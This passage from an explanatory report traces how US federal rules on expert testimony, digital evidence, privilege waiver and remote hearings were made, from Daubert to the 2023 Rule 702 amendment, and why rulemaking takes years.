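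Most of the other amendments in the 1992 package took effect in December 1993. If Rule 702 had gone forward with them, the Court would have sent Congress a written reliability requirement by May 1, 1993, two months before it announced one in *Daubert*. Sending the amendment through a new committee delayed it by seven years, though the text adopted in 2000 was more specific than "reasonably reliable".

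### What Daubert required

The families of two children with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because their methods were not generally accepted. Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the Evidence Rules had replaced this test, which came from *Frye*. The Court read the reference to scientific "knowledge" in Rule 702 as requiring trial judges to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant.

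The Court suggested five things for judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards that control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

None of these is decisive, and the list is not complete. The last item is Frye's question. In the imaginary bakery case, the expert might apply a formula to the temperature log to calculate when the flour spoiled. The judge could ask whether anyone had checked the formula against real flour, how often it gave the wrong date, and whether food scientists use it.

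Lawyers on both sides found support in the opinion. Blackmun wrote of the "liberal thrust" of the Evidence Rules and of cross-examination as the way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", but he also gave trial judges a "gatekeeping role". The new test did not help the families. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court excluded the same experts under the new standard, saying they had offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability.

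Two later decisions settled some of the resulting disputes. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court allowed judges to examine how an expert reasons from the data to a conclusion, and to exclude the opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between them. If the bakery's expert had data only from one-kilogram bags and drew conclusions about a full warehouse, the judge could find the gap too wide. Some appeals courts had also been quicker to overturn a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert than a decision to admit one. The Court told them to defer equally to both.

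*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an expert who had examined a failed tire. The Court held that judges' duty to check reliability covers all experts, not just scientists, so lawyers could no longer avoid scrutiny by calling an expert's work technical rather than scientific. Judges could adapt the five considerations or use others. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who claims to distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. A judge could not reasonably expect peer-reviewed papers from the tester, but could ask whether others in the trade would accept the method.

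### The 2000 amendment

The new evidence committee discussed expert testimony twice in 1994. It decided unanimously that it was too early to know what effect *Daubert* would have and that courts needed more experience with the decision.

Congress was less patient, and in January 1995 the new Republican majority in the House proposed its own version of Rule 702 for civil cases. It would have excluded scientific opinions unless the judge found them "scientifically valid and reliable". Judge Ralph Winter, the committee's chair, objected that the bill left out technical experts and that requiring "validity" went beyond *Daubert*. *Congressional Action to Amend Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Farrell, 1997) called the effort a "mischievous attempt" to codify the decision. The House text did not become law, but a 1997 Senate bill contained much the same language.

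The committee returned to the subject that April in response to renewed interest in Congress. By October it agreed unanimously that there were now enough decisions, and enough conflict among them, to justify considering an amendment. In April 1998 the members voted 9 to 1 to publish a draft. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 6-7, 1998* (1998), they were reacting to the split among the courts and particularly to attempts in Congress to write "problematic language" into the rule. Without that pressure, the committee might well have waited longer.

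One of the main conflicts was over how far the judge's inquiry extends. Capra, the committee's reporter, put it in terms of DNA. A judge might need to find only that DNA identification works in general, or might also need to find that the laboratory ran this particular test properly. The amendment required both. Under the 2000 text, an expert could testify only if:

1. the testimony was based on sufficient facts or data;
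2. it was the product of reliable principles and methods;
3. the witness had applied those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

The committee had already decided that its draft amendment would cover every kind of expert when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Kumho Tire*. The Court cited the draft's committee note in its decision, and the committee then cited the decision in the final note. Some opponents argued that the amendment would take decisions away from juries. According to minutes posted by U.S. Courts, the committee answered that *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* already required judges to screen experts, so plaintiffs would face the same scrutiny without an amendment.

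The new text took effect on December 1, 2000. That was about 28 months after publication, six and a half years after the new committee first discussed the issue, seven and a half years after *Daubert*, and about 25 years after Congress enacted a rule that left the question open. Most lawyers already knew by then that judges must check reliability, but they had to wait for the new text to get a national answer on exactly what judges must check. Some courts did not adopt the committee's answer.

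### Courts that kept the older tests

Part of the trouble was the 2000 committee note, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 28, Appendix* (2023), which, like *Daubert*, could be used to support either a strict or a lenient approach. Capra had told the committee that the amendment and note envisioned a more rigorous approach than some courts were taking. But the note also included the line "the rejection of expert testimony is the exception rather than the rule". The standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, appeared only in a brief passage of the note, which runs to several pages, and not in the rule itself.

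Bernstein and Lasker collected decisions in which appeals courts disregarded the 2000 amendment. In a 2014 case about contaminated groundwater, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the judge should look only at whether the expert's method was reliable and let the jury decide whether the expert had applied it properly. The amendment had given that second question to the judge. The court also rejected the reasoning of an earlier case that the committee had quoted in its note explaining the amendment.

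Another 2014 decision, from the appeals court in St. Louis, revived the claims of a plaintiff who blamed baby formula for an infant's injury. The court applied a three-part summary from a 2008 opinion instead of the rule's text. The 2008 opinion had quoted one from 2001, which had quoted a treatise. The judges also wrote that *Daubert* called for the "liberal admission" of experts, a phrase from a line of cases that goes back to a 1991 decision, two years before *Daubert*. An old standard can survive long after a rule has changed because judges and their clerks tend to start from their own court's last opinion.

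The article does not measure how common such rulings were, and it acknowledges that many courts had applied the amended rule faithfully. Its examples come mostly from civil suits against companies. In criminal cases, the experts whom judges failed to screen usually worked for the prosecution.

In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee found that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence consistently to a particular person or source. It also found that federal appeals courts had not set clear or consistent scientific standards in criminal cases. Courts rarely changed their approach after the report. In 2015 Washington's public defenders, citing the Innocence Project, told a court that unreliable forensic evidence had contributed to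 nearly half of the wrongful convictions that DNA testing had overturned. Yet the report did not lead to a rules project, and one on forensic evidence did not begin until seven years after it was published.

### The 2023 amendment

The project that did follow began in 2016, when Eric Lander phoned Capra. Lander was co-leading a study of forensic evidence for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and he asked whether the evidence committee could write a note setting standards for forensic testimony. Capra explained that a note must accompany an amendment. Lander then asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach a long note. It could not, because notes are supposed to explain the change in the text. Capra (2024) recounts the exchange in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*.

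The council's report, also from 2016, covered methods for comparing features such as fingerprints, bite marks and the marks that guns leave on ammunition. It found that bite-mark comparison was far from meeting scientific standards. In 2017 the evidence committee held a symposium with Lander, statisticians, judges and Justice Department officials. Capra left convinced that nearly all the forensic disciplines were subjective and lacked established error rates, and that examiners routinely claimed more certainty than their methods allowed. Around the same time, he told the committee about Bernstein and Lasker's article. A subcommittee took on both problems.

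Forensic evidence was the harder problem. Capra first drafted a separate rule for forensic experts, numbered 707 (the later draft on AI reused the number). It would have required empirical studies showing that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected it because it overlapped with Rule 702, "forensic" was hard to define, and singling out one profession looked unfair. The committee also turned down a manual of best practices and a note detailing scientific standards, which new research could make obsolete.

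Capra then proposed a sentence forbidding any expert to overstate a conclusion. In a digest of reported federal criminal cases, he had found that a forensic expert overstated a conclusion in about a quarter. The Justice Department opposed the proposal. It was writing its own guidelines for its examiners' testimony and suggested that the committee monitor the results. "Monitoring and studies are where rule amendments go to die," Capra wrote. The guidelines did not bind state examiners, who testify in many federal cases, and a defendant could not enforce them. Other committee members worried that lawyers would fight over every adverb an expert used.

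The eventual compromise changed a few words of Rule 702(d). The rule had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods. It now requires that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them, which directs the judge to the conclusion itself. Because the committee now had a change in the text to explain, it could add a paragraph on forensic evidence to the note. Capra, Judge Patrick Schiltz and the Justice Department negotiated that paragraph word by word.

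Some members also wondered why the committee should write the standard of proof into this one rule when it already applied to nearly all of them. The Supreme Court had held in 1987 that judges decide questions of admissibility by a preponderance of the evidence, and *Daubert* repeated this in a footnote. Schiltz answered that a lawyer would have to go from the 2000 note to the *Daubert* footnote to the 1987 case to find the standard, and that Rule 104(a), which that case interpreted, did not mention one.

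The draft attracted more than 500 comments, many of them hostile, according to a committee report that Open Casebook reproduces. Almost all the criticism concerned the phrase "preponderance of the evidence". Some commenters thought it would stop judges from considering inadmissible material when they assessed an expert, and others thought it would shift fact-finding from the jury to the judge. The committee replaced it with "more likely than not", which means the same thing. Many opponents also complained that the amendment would end a presumption that expert testimony is reliable. Capra took these complaints as proof that the amendment was necessary, because there was no such presumption.

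Mauskopf's *Transmittal of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2022) carried the final version to the Supreme Court.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Lander calls Capra | 2016 |
| Committee holds symposium and begins work | 2017 |
| Public comment opens | August 2021 |
| Judicial Conference sends the rule to the Supreme Court | October 19, 2022 |
| Supreme Court adopts the rule | April 24, 2023 |
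| Rule takes effect | December 1, 2023 |

The amendment took about six years from notice, or seven from the phone call. It took about 28 months from publication, as did the 2000 amendment and the 2006 discovery rules. The committee spent the four years before publication deciding how small a change it could make.

For each main element of today's standard, the Supreme Court announced the requirement before it appeared in the rule, but the gaps vary widely:

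| What the judge must do | Supreme Court | Text of Rule 702 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the expert's methods reliable | *Daubert*, 1993 | 2000 | 7 years |
| Check the reasoning from data to conclusion | *Joiner*, 1997 | 2000 | 3 years |
| Check experts outside science too | *Kumho Tire*, 1999 | 2000 | Under 2 years |
| Find reliability more likely than not | *Daubert* footnote, 1993 | 2023 | 30 years |

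The longest gap is for the preponderance standard, which seemed too obvious to write down. The committee has since decided that the standard's absence caused confusion beyond Rule 702. In May 2026 it voted unanimously to seek comment on adding the standard to Rule 104(a), which would apply it to most questions of admissibility, as Furman reported that month.

### One firearms comparison under three standards

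Suppose police find a cartridge case at the scene of a shooting and a pistol in the suspect's car. An examiner test-fires the pistol, compares the marks on its cartridge case with those on the one from the scene under a microscope, and concludes that the same gun fired both. No fixed number of matching marks is required, so the conclusion depends on her judgment. She wants to tell the jury that she is 100% certain.

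Under Frye, the judge asks whether the relevant field accepts the technique. If that field is firearms examiners, it plainly does, because their jobs depend on the technique, and the jury hears the full claim. A judge who consulted statisticians might get a different answer, but courts applying Frye had little reason to look beyond the profession when they had admitted the technique for decades.

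Under *Daubert*, the defense has more to argue about. Researchers can test whether examiners match cartridge cases correctly, which favors admission. General acceptance among examiners favors it too. The lack of a fixed standard for a match counts against it, as does any shortage of good studies on error rates. Because no single consideration is decisive, the judge can rule either way, and an appeals court will usually defer. In practice the examiner would probably have testified. In 2013, 20 years after *Daubert* and four years after the National Research Council's report, a federal judge in Puerto Rico let a ballistics expert claim 100% certainty, citing a "long-standing tradition" of letting qualified ballistics experts testify without restriction.

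Under the 2023 text, the prosecutor must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not that the examiner had enough data, used a reliable method and reached an opinion the method can support. The judge cannot leave these questions to the jury, and will exclude the testimony if the method is too weak. If the judge admits the testimony, the committee note says that the examiner should not claim to be 100% certain when the method is subjective, and that the judge should obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. In 2016, PCAST found only one suitably designed study of firearms comparison, and from it estimated about one false match in 66. An examiner who reports that figure instead of claiming certainty helps jurors decide how much weight to give the testimony.

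The examiner might still try to call her conclusion a "source identification", a term that the Justice Department's guidelines allowed and that the department distinguished from a "match". Capra wrote that officials explained the distinction to him at four meetings but that he never understood it. The rule does not ban the term, so two judges applying the same text could disagree about whether to let her use it in front of the jury.

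### Did the changes alter rulings?

*Daubert* probably made federal judges more demanding of expert testimony in civil cases. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed roughly 300 federal trial judges in 1991 and again in 1998, asking each about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony in Federal Civil Trials* (Carol Krafka, Joe Cecil and colleagues, 2002) reports that the share of judges who had limited or excluded some of the testimony rose from 25% in 1991 to 41% in 1998. The surveys may understate the change because they leave out cases that ended before trial, including those that ended because the judge had excluded the plaintiff's only expert.

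*Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision* (2001), a RAND study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, instead analyzed 399 written opinions that federal trial courts issued from January 1980 to June 1999. After *Daubert*, judges examined reliability more closely and excluded a larger share of the evidence that lawyers challenged. This share rose until about 1997 and then fell. It may have fallen because lawyers who knew the standard chose better experts or dropped weak ones, rather than because judges became more lenient. The share also depends on which experts the other side challenges, so it changes if challenges become routine.

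Neither study can separate the effect of *Daubert*'s wording from that of the growing suspicion of experts that led to the case. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon 2005) tests the wording by looking at how often defendants sued in state court move their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* excludes more experts than *Frye*, defendants in states that use *Frye* should move cases more often. Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997 while New York kept *Frye*, so Connecticut's rate should have fallen relative to New York's. Cheng and Yoon found no significant difference. They concluded that a state's choice between the two tests makes little practical difference in injury suits, perhaps because *Daubert* made judges more skeptical whichever test they officially used.

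Defendants' choices are an indirect measure, since lawyers also move cases for other reasons, such as the jury pool. But the finding fits the history. If judges respond more to a prominent Supreme Court decision than to the exact words of a standard, an amendment that mostly restates the decision should have a smaller effect. That would also explain why civil and criminal cases diverged under the same text. Criminal courts had decades of precedent for admitting fingerprint and firearms examiners, and they did not reconsider it after *Daubert*.

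Kateland Jackson and Andrew Trask (2021) produced the best-known count of rulings from before the 2023 amendment. They reviewed 1,059 federal trial court opinions on Rule 702 from 2020 for Lawyers for Civil Justice, the defense-side group that campaigned for the amendment. In 65% of the opinions, the judge did not cite the preponderance standard. Some judges cited both that standard and a presumption in favor of admitting experts, which the law firm FMG Law pointed out are inconsistent. But a judge can apply a standard without naming it, so the 65% figure doesn't show how many judges failed to apply it. This is partly why the committee declined to list offending cases in its note. A judge who called a flaw a question for the jury might already have found the testimony reliable enough to admit.

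Some appeals courts have clearly noticed the amendment. In 2021, more than two years before the new text took effect, the federal appeals court in Richmond drew on the committee's work when it overturned a verdict for the plaintiff in a wrongful death case. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony Under Federal Rule of Evidence* presents this as an early example of the rule at work. In August 2025 the western appeals court, which had left so much to juries in 2014, ruled in *Engilis v. Monsanto* that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admission. That ruling came 25 years after the 2000 amendment, which the court had disregarded. Both cases concerned experts for plaintiffs suing companies, but the forensic examiners who prompted Lander's call testify mainly in criminal cases, where a defendant who pleads guilty never gets a ruling on the expert.

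## Which technologies got a quick rule, and which got none?

Electronic discovery and expert testimony were broad subjects that set plaintiffs against defendants, so their histories may make the rulemakers look slower than they usually are. Several narrower problems got a rule or a statute in less than four years. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed courthouses in 2020, Congress took only weeks to allow remote criminal hearings. The evidence committee considered two proposals on electronic evidence and declined to write rules. Software that sorts documents for lawyers became an accepted part of discovery without a rule.

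### Four ideas from one day in 2014

On April 4, 2014, the evidence committee held a symposium on electronic evidence. According to the minutes of its meeting that day, Capra predicted that the speakers' proposals would make up most of the committee's agenda for the next year. The committee began considering four ideas about digital evidence at that time. Two became rules in December 2017, one became a guide, and the fourth produced neither.

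The easiest proposal came from John Haried, a Justice Department lawyer. To authenticate a computer record, a party often had to call a technician to explain how the computer had made it. The other side seldom had real doubts and often conceded that the record was authentic at the last minute, after the party had paid to bring the witness. Haried suggested that the technician sign a certificate instead, as the rules already allowed for business records.

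Rule 902(13) now covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. In the bakery case, a technician could certify that the warehouse's system records temperatures accurately and that the exhibit is its log. The bakery would send the certificate and the log to the warehouse company before trial, and if the company did not object, the technician would not have to testify at trial. The company could still argue that the readings were wrong, because the certificate proves only where the log came from.

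Technicians usually check copied data by comparing hash values, which are numbers that an algorithm calculates from a file's contents. Two files with the same value are almost certainly identical. Haried's draft used the term "hash value", but members worried that technology would make it obsolete and substituted "process of digital identification", according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 24, 2014* (2014). Hash values are still the usual method, so the broader wording has made little difference so far.

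The draft drew few comments, and most were favorable. Some law professors objected that certificates could violate a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses. The committee answered that the Supreme Court had accepted certificates that only authenticate another item. It is hard to tell how much money the two rules have saved, because when a certificate works, there is no dispute for a judge to rule on.

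### The old-documents exception

Capra raised the second idea himself. Rule 803(16), an exception to the hearsay rule, let a party use any statement in an authentic document more than 20 years old to prove that the statement was true. Age does not make a document truthful, but lawyers used the exception so rarely that nobody had bothered to remove it. Capra pointed out that people keep digital files far more readily than paper, and emails and web pages from the 1990s would soon be 20 years old. One member wanted to eliminate the exception "before people discover it exists."

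That October the committee had still not found a reported case of a court admitting old electronic information this way. One member called the exception a time bomb, while the Justice Department preferred to wait and watch. The absence of cases proved little, because the exception let in any authentic old document, so the other side had no hearsay objection for a judge to rule on. In April 2015 the committee voted unanimously to seek comment on abolishing the exception.

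The public sent more than 200 comments, almost all negative, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 29, 2016* (2016). Lawyers explained that old papers were often their main proof in cases about asbestos, pollution, lost insurance policies and sexual abuse by clergy. *Ancient Documents, Hearsay and Upcoming Changes*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that eight US senators also objected. A law review article, *Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception*, called the feared flood of electronic files a theoretical possibility.

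The committee considered six ways to narrow the exception instead. Limiting it to paper would not work, since people scan old paper and print new files. Raising the age to 30 years would only postpone the problem. The committee chose to keep the exception for documents prepared before January 1, 1998. The cases in the comments all relied on documents from before that date, so the main objection no longer applied, and the committee did not publish the rule again.

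The amendment took effect on December 1, 2017, one month before the first documents it excludes would have turned 20. Few rules take effect before the problem they address, and because this one did, nobody can say whether the flood would have come. Any harm will fall on later plaintiffs, such as a worker who falls ill in 2040 and needs a memo from 1999. The committee expected them to rely on Rule 807, a catch-all exception for trustworthy hearsay. Commenters had complained that courts read Rule 807 narrowly, and an amendment that took effect on December 1, 2019, made it somewhat easier to use.

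### A guide instead of a rule

Gregory Joseph, a New York lawyer and former committee member, brought draft rules to the symposium for authenticating emails, texts and websites, based on dozens of court decisions. Suppose the bakery finds a social media post under the warehouse manager's name, joking about the heat. To show that the manager wrote it, the bakery could point out that the post mentions a broken fan only staff knew about, or that the manager replied to comments on it. The weight of each clue depends on the case.

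Members admired the drafts but thought them too detailed for a rule. Several also feared that rulemaking was so slow that specific tests would be out of date before they took effect. Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who chaired the Standing Committee, had already suggested a set of best practices instead. Capra, Joseph and Judge Paul Grimm wrote one, and the evidence committee approved the final draft in April 2016, two years after the symposium. The writers could cite as many cases as they liked and revise the guide without waiting for Congress.

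The guide is not binding. The committee was unsure whether to put its name on it and asked the Standing Committee. Grimm, Capra and Joseph take sole responsibility for the contents of *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2017), the published article based on the project.

For ordinary social media, the decision not to write a rule looks sound. Courts disagreed at first. In 2011 Maryland's highest court overturned a murder conviction because prosecutors had not done enough to show that the defendant's girlfriend had created a threatening MySpace page. In 2015 the same court adopted the low bar for authenticating evidence that federal courts apply under Rule 901. By then, a rule written for MySpace would have been out of date.

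### The hearsay exception for text messages

The fourth idea never became a rule. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in *eHearsay* (2013), proposed a new exception for recorded messages in which witnesses describe an event soon after it happens and before any lawsuit. Suppose the bakery's driver texted a friend in the evening about the heat in the warehouse that morning, and has since died. An existing exception covers statements made during an event or immediately afterward, but the text probably came too late. Bellin's exception could have let the jury see it.

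Bellin's proposed hearsay exception was similar to one that the original drafters of the Evidence Rules approved in the 1970s but Congress rejected. In response to an earlier proposal by Bellin to tighten an existing exception, Liesa Richter (2012) had argued that electronic hearsay is still human communication, whatever its format. At the October 2014 meeting, the Justice Department's representative and the public defender reported that their colleagues uniformly opposed Bellin's new exception. One member worried that people who post about an event hours later may be repeating what they read online.

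The committee declined the proposal but asked Capra and its consultant, Kenneth Broun, to watch for signs that the exception was needed. By the following spring, Capra had found no indication in federal cases that judges were excluding reliable electronic messages or misusing other exceptions to admit them. Daniel Blinka, a law professor in Wisconsin, reported that the state's version of the exception had caused little controversy and that judges were generally satisfied with it, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 17, 2015* (2015).

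That conclusion depends on reported cases, which the committee had considered nearly useless when it studied old documents. Texts are different because a judge who excludes one at least makes a ruling. But Broun acknowledged that appeals courts seldom review such rulings, and a lawyer who expects to lose may never offer the text. The evidence supports the committee's choice but doesn't settle the matter.

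### Accidental waiver of privilege

Email made confidential legal advice expensive to protect. In some courts, a party that gave the other side a privileged message by mistake lost the privilege for that message, and sometimes for others on the same subject. Companies therefore paid lawyers to check huge numbers of emails before handing them over. The 2006 discovery rules did not settle whether the privilege survived such a mistake.

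The rulemakers needed Congress to settle that question because, as Kaufman and Black explained in *Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2007), the rule dealt with privilege and would bind state courts on some issues. In 2006 James Sensenbrenner, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, suggested that the judiciary propose a rule. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Passes New Federal Rule of Evidence to Address Privilege Issues* attributes his suggestion to concern about discovery costs, especially for electronic information.

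The evidence committee published a draft that August, received more than 70 comments and heard more than 30 witnesses. Rosenthal, who by then chaired the Standing Committee, sent a revised version to Congress in September 2007. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent the following February. It then stalled in the House for six months, during which Rosenthal "worked tirelessly" for it, according to the *Legislative Report Jan 2009* (2009). The House passed the judiciary's text unchanged on September 8, 2008, and President Bush signed it on September 19 (Alden 2008).

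Under Rule 502, a party that produces a privileged document by accident in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly to fix the mistake. A judge can also order in advance that producing a document in the case will not waive the privilege, and the order binds other federal and state courts. With such an order, the warehouse company could produce the manager's emails without worrying that a customer could use a stray message to its lawyer in another lawsuit.

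Congress saved little time after the draft was published in August 2006. Under the ordinary procedure, the rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2008, only ten weeks after Bush signed the law. Sensenbrenner's request saved more time before publication, because it gave the committee a reason to act, and the committee had a draft ready for comment the same year.

The rule resolved the conflict among federal courts over accidental disclosure but had a more limited effect on costs. Many lawyers did not ask for the advance orders, and the committee later sponsored a symposium on how to increase the rule's use.

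### Remote hearings during the pandemic

When courthouses closed in March 2020, judges in civil and bankruptcy cases could already hold hearings by video. The criminal rules mostly required people to attend in person. They allowed video for some proceedings, such as arraignments, if the defendant consented, but not for felony guilty pleas or sentencing. The judiciary had no fast way to amend these rules, so it needed a statute.

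U.S. Courts' *In COVID-19, Judicial Conference Met Its Ultimate Challenge* (2022) describes what happened next. Congressional staff suggested rewriting the criminal rules directly. Campbell, then chair of the Standing Committee, and his colleagues took a day to decide instead on a temporary authorization that would leave the rules unchanged. He later said they had "nine or 10 days" for the whole job. They listed about a dozen proceedings that could be held remotely, and public defenders insisted that each defendant had to consent. On March 24 a Senate staffer told Campbell that the provision would probably not make it into the CARES Act, the pandemic relief bill, but it was back in by the next morning.

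The act became law on March 27. Two days later the Judicial Conference made the emergency finding the act required, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US District Courts May Temporarily Excuse Personal Appearances in Federal Criminal Cases*. Chief judges could then authorize remote hearings in their own courts, subject to review every 90 days.

According to the judiciary, the law worked, and few federal courts built up large backlogs. It lasted much longer than planned. Three years after the first lockdowns, one court issued its *Twelfth Amended Special Order* (2023) to extend remote hearings again. The authority expired that May, after the national emergency ended.

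The CARES Act also told the judiciary to consider permanent rules for future emergencies, as the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *CARES Act Project Regarding Emergency Rules* (2021) explains. This time the committees followed the normal steps. Criminal Rule 62 allows some remote proceedings, and Civil Rule 87 relaxes certain deadlines and requirements for delivering court papers. Both rules apply only if the Judicial Conference declares that extraordinary circumstances have substantially impaired a court's ability to function. They took effect on December 1, 2023, nearly seven months after the temporary powers ended. If the pandemic had been shorter and another had begun before that date, the courts would have had to ask Congress for temporary powers again.

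Rulemaking on remote testimony in civil trials has moved at the usual pace. The civil rules committee set up a subcommittee on it in April 2024, according to the law firm Bailey Glasser. The subcommittee first proposed a rule change on where a subpoena can require a remote witness to appear, then took up the harder question of when a judge should allow remote testimony.

### Software that reviews documents

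By about 2010, some lawsuits involved millions of emails, far more than the parties could afford to have lawyers read. Computer-assisted review was an early use of machine learning in litigation. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses the labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers then check and correct the results, usually over several rounds.

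Firms hesitated to use the software until a judge had approved it. In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use in a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis, which had about three million documents to search. He cited studies in which such methods did at least as well as people reading every document. The plaintiffs challenged the plan, and the district judge upheld it that April. In 2015 Peck wrote that it was now settled law that courts would let a party use the software if it wanted to. A year later he refused to make New York City use it when the city preferred keyword searches.

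The rulemakers never wrote a rule on software that parties train to find relevant documents in discovery. The committee note to the 2015 discovery amendments encouraged judges and lawyers to consider new search methods as they became reliable, but it did not endorse a product or technique. Not writing a rule was the right choice for the basic question of whether parties could use the software, which courts answered in about three years. Lawyers still argue over how much a party must reveal about how it trained the software. A rule could have settled that, though one drafted in 2012 would have covered an early generation of the technology.

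### What the quick cases had in common

| Problem | Starting point | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal hearings | March 2020 | CARES Act, March 2020 | About 10 days of drafting |
| Accidental waiver of privilege | Request from Congress, 2006 | Rule 502, September 2008 | Under 3 years |
| Certified electronic records | April 2014 | Rules 902(13) and (14), December 2017 | 3 years 8 months |
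| Old digital documents | April 2014 | Rule 803(16) amended, December 2017 | 3 years 8 months |
| Future court emergencies | March 2020 | Civil Rule 87 and others, December 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Authenticating social media | April 2014 | Guide, 2016 | 2 years |
| Hearsay in electronic messages | April 2014 | No rule | None |
| Computer-assisted review | Court approval, 2012 | No rule | None |

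The two rules from 2014 were easy to write because they left judges little to weigh. A judge can easily check whether a qualified person has signed a certificate, and a document's date is usually clear. Joseph's drafts failed because they covered judgments that vary from case to case. Rule 502 is an exception. Under it, judges must decide whether a party took "reasonable steps", but it had a powerful sponsor in Congress and offered savings to almost anyone with a lot of email.

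Having few opponents helped a proposal, but one could still succeed after strong early opposition. The old-documents proposal was deeply unpopular until the committee gave its critics nearly everything they wanted. The 1998 cutoff protected every kind of case they had described. It put the burden on future litigants, who did not object because they did not yet know the change would affect them.

The wording of the existing rules mattered too, because a new rule is most urgent when the old text forbids a sensible response to a new technology. Judges could accept document-review software and social media posts under general standards that did not mention any technology. But the criminal rules required people to be in the courtroom, and judges could not interpret that to allow a video call.

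Congress was much faster than the committees only in the pandemic, when it had an emergency, a bill certain to pass and a temporary measure that the judiciary had drafted. Without those, even a popular proposal could sit in the House for six months. The ordinary rulemaking process took three years and eight months even for the certificate rules, which had almost no opponents, and the emergency rules, which Congress had requested.

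## Why does rulemaking take so long?

Most of the delay comes before the public sees a draft. The period of study before publication has lasted from a few months to eight years. Once the draft is published, the remaining steps take about 2.3 years for almost any rule.

| Rule | Committee took notice | Draft published | Took effect | Years before publication | Years after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
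| Accidental waiver of privilege | 2006 | August 2006 | September 2008 | Under 1 | 2.1 |
| Certified electronic records; old documents | April 2014 | August 2015 | December 2017 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Court emergencies | March 2020 | August 2021 | December 2023 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| AI output (proposed Rule 707) | 2022 or 2023 | August 2025 | No date set | 2 to 3 | Unknown |
| Lost electronic data | May 2010 | August 2013 | December 2015 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
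| Reliability of experts | 1994 | August 1998 | December 2000 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Standard of proof for experts | 2017 | August 2021 | December 2023 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Full redaction of taxpayer numbers | 2022 | August 2026 | December 2028 at the earliest | 4 | 2.3 |
| Witnesses' earlier statements | By 2018 | August 2024 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 6 or more | 2.3 |
| Past convictions (Rule 609) | Fall 2017 | August 2025 | December 2027 (now in doubt) | Nearly 8 | 2.3 |
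| Electronic discovery | 1996 | August 2004 | December 2006 | 8 | 2.3 |

The last column hardly varies because rulemaking follows a set calendar. The 2013 civil package drew hundreds of times as many comments as the change to the rule on witnesses' earlier statements, yet both followed the same schedule. The statute sets only the final seven months, and the judiciary's own comment period and meeting dates account for most of the rest. The privilege rule is the exception because Congress enacted it directly.

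The delays are longer when measured from other starting points. The electronic discovery rules took 24 years from the first known court disputes, and the reliability requirement for experts took about 15. Counting from the civil rules committee's abandoned 1991 draft would add about three years to the table's figure for the expert requirement.

The row on taxpayer numbers concerns a problem that electronic filing created. In 2002 Congress ordered the judiciary to write privacy rules for court documents that people could now read online, but the rules did not take effect until December 2007. They let filers leave the last four digits of a Social Security number visible. In 2022 Senator Ron Wyden suggested hiding those digits too, and the committees took four years to produce a draft, according to a September 2026 report to the Judicial Conference.

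### Explanations for the years of study

Twice-yearly meetings and small staffs affect every project, so they cannot explain why the certificates for electronic records took 16 months of study while Rule 609 took nearly eight years. But they do lengthen the delay when members disagree, because a question that isn't settled in April normally has to wait until October.

A small staff also limits how many projects a committee can run at once. In fall 2017, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered suggestions to change Rule 609 and Rule 106, which lets a party complete a misleading excerpt from a statement (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2017). The committee took up a proposal to abolish Rule 609 in October 2023, when the change to Rule 106 was about to take effect that December, alongside the change to the rule on experts. The committee seems to have put off Rule 609 until it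 had finished with Rule 106, although members' doubts about Rule 609 probably also contributed to the delay.

The need to write rules that fit every kind of federal case causes more visible delays. It used up about two of the three years that the subcommittee on lost data took before publication, because the subcommittee worked on detailed preservation duties that it then abandoned. Wyden's suggestion looked much simpler, but it involved several advisory committees. Surveys by the Federal Judicial Center found that many bankruptcy specialists opposed removing the last four digits of Social Security numbers, so the draft keeps them in bankruptcy cases. The appellate committee was ready to publish a proposal for extra protection in appeals until April 2026. The Justice Department and others then objected to the cost of redacting long records, and the committee set up a subcommittee instead.

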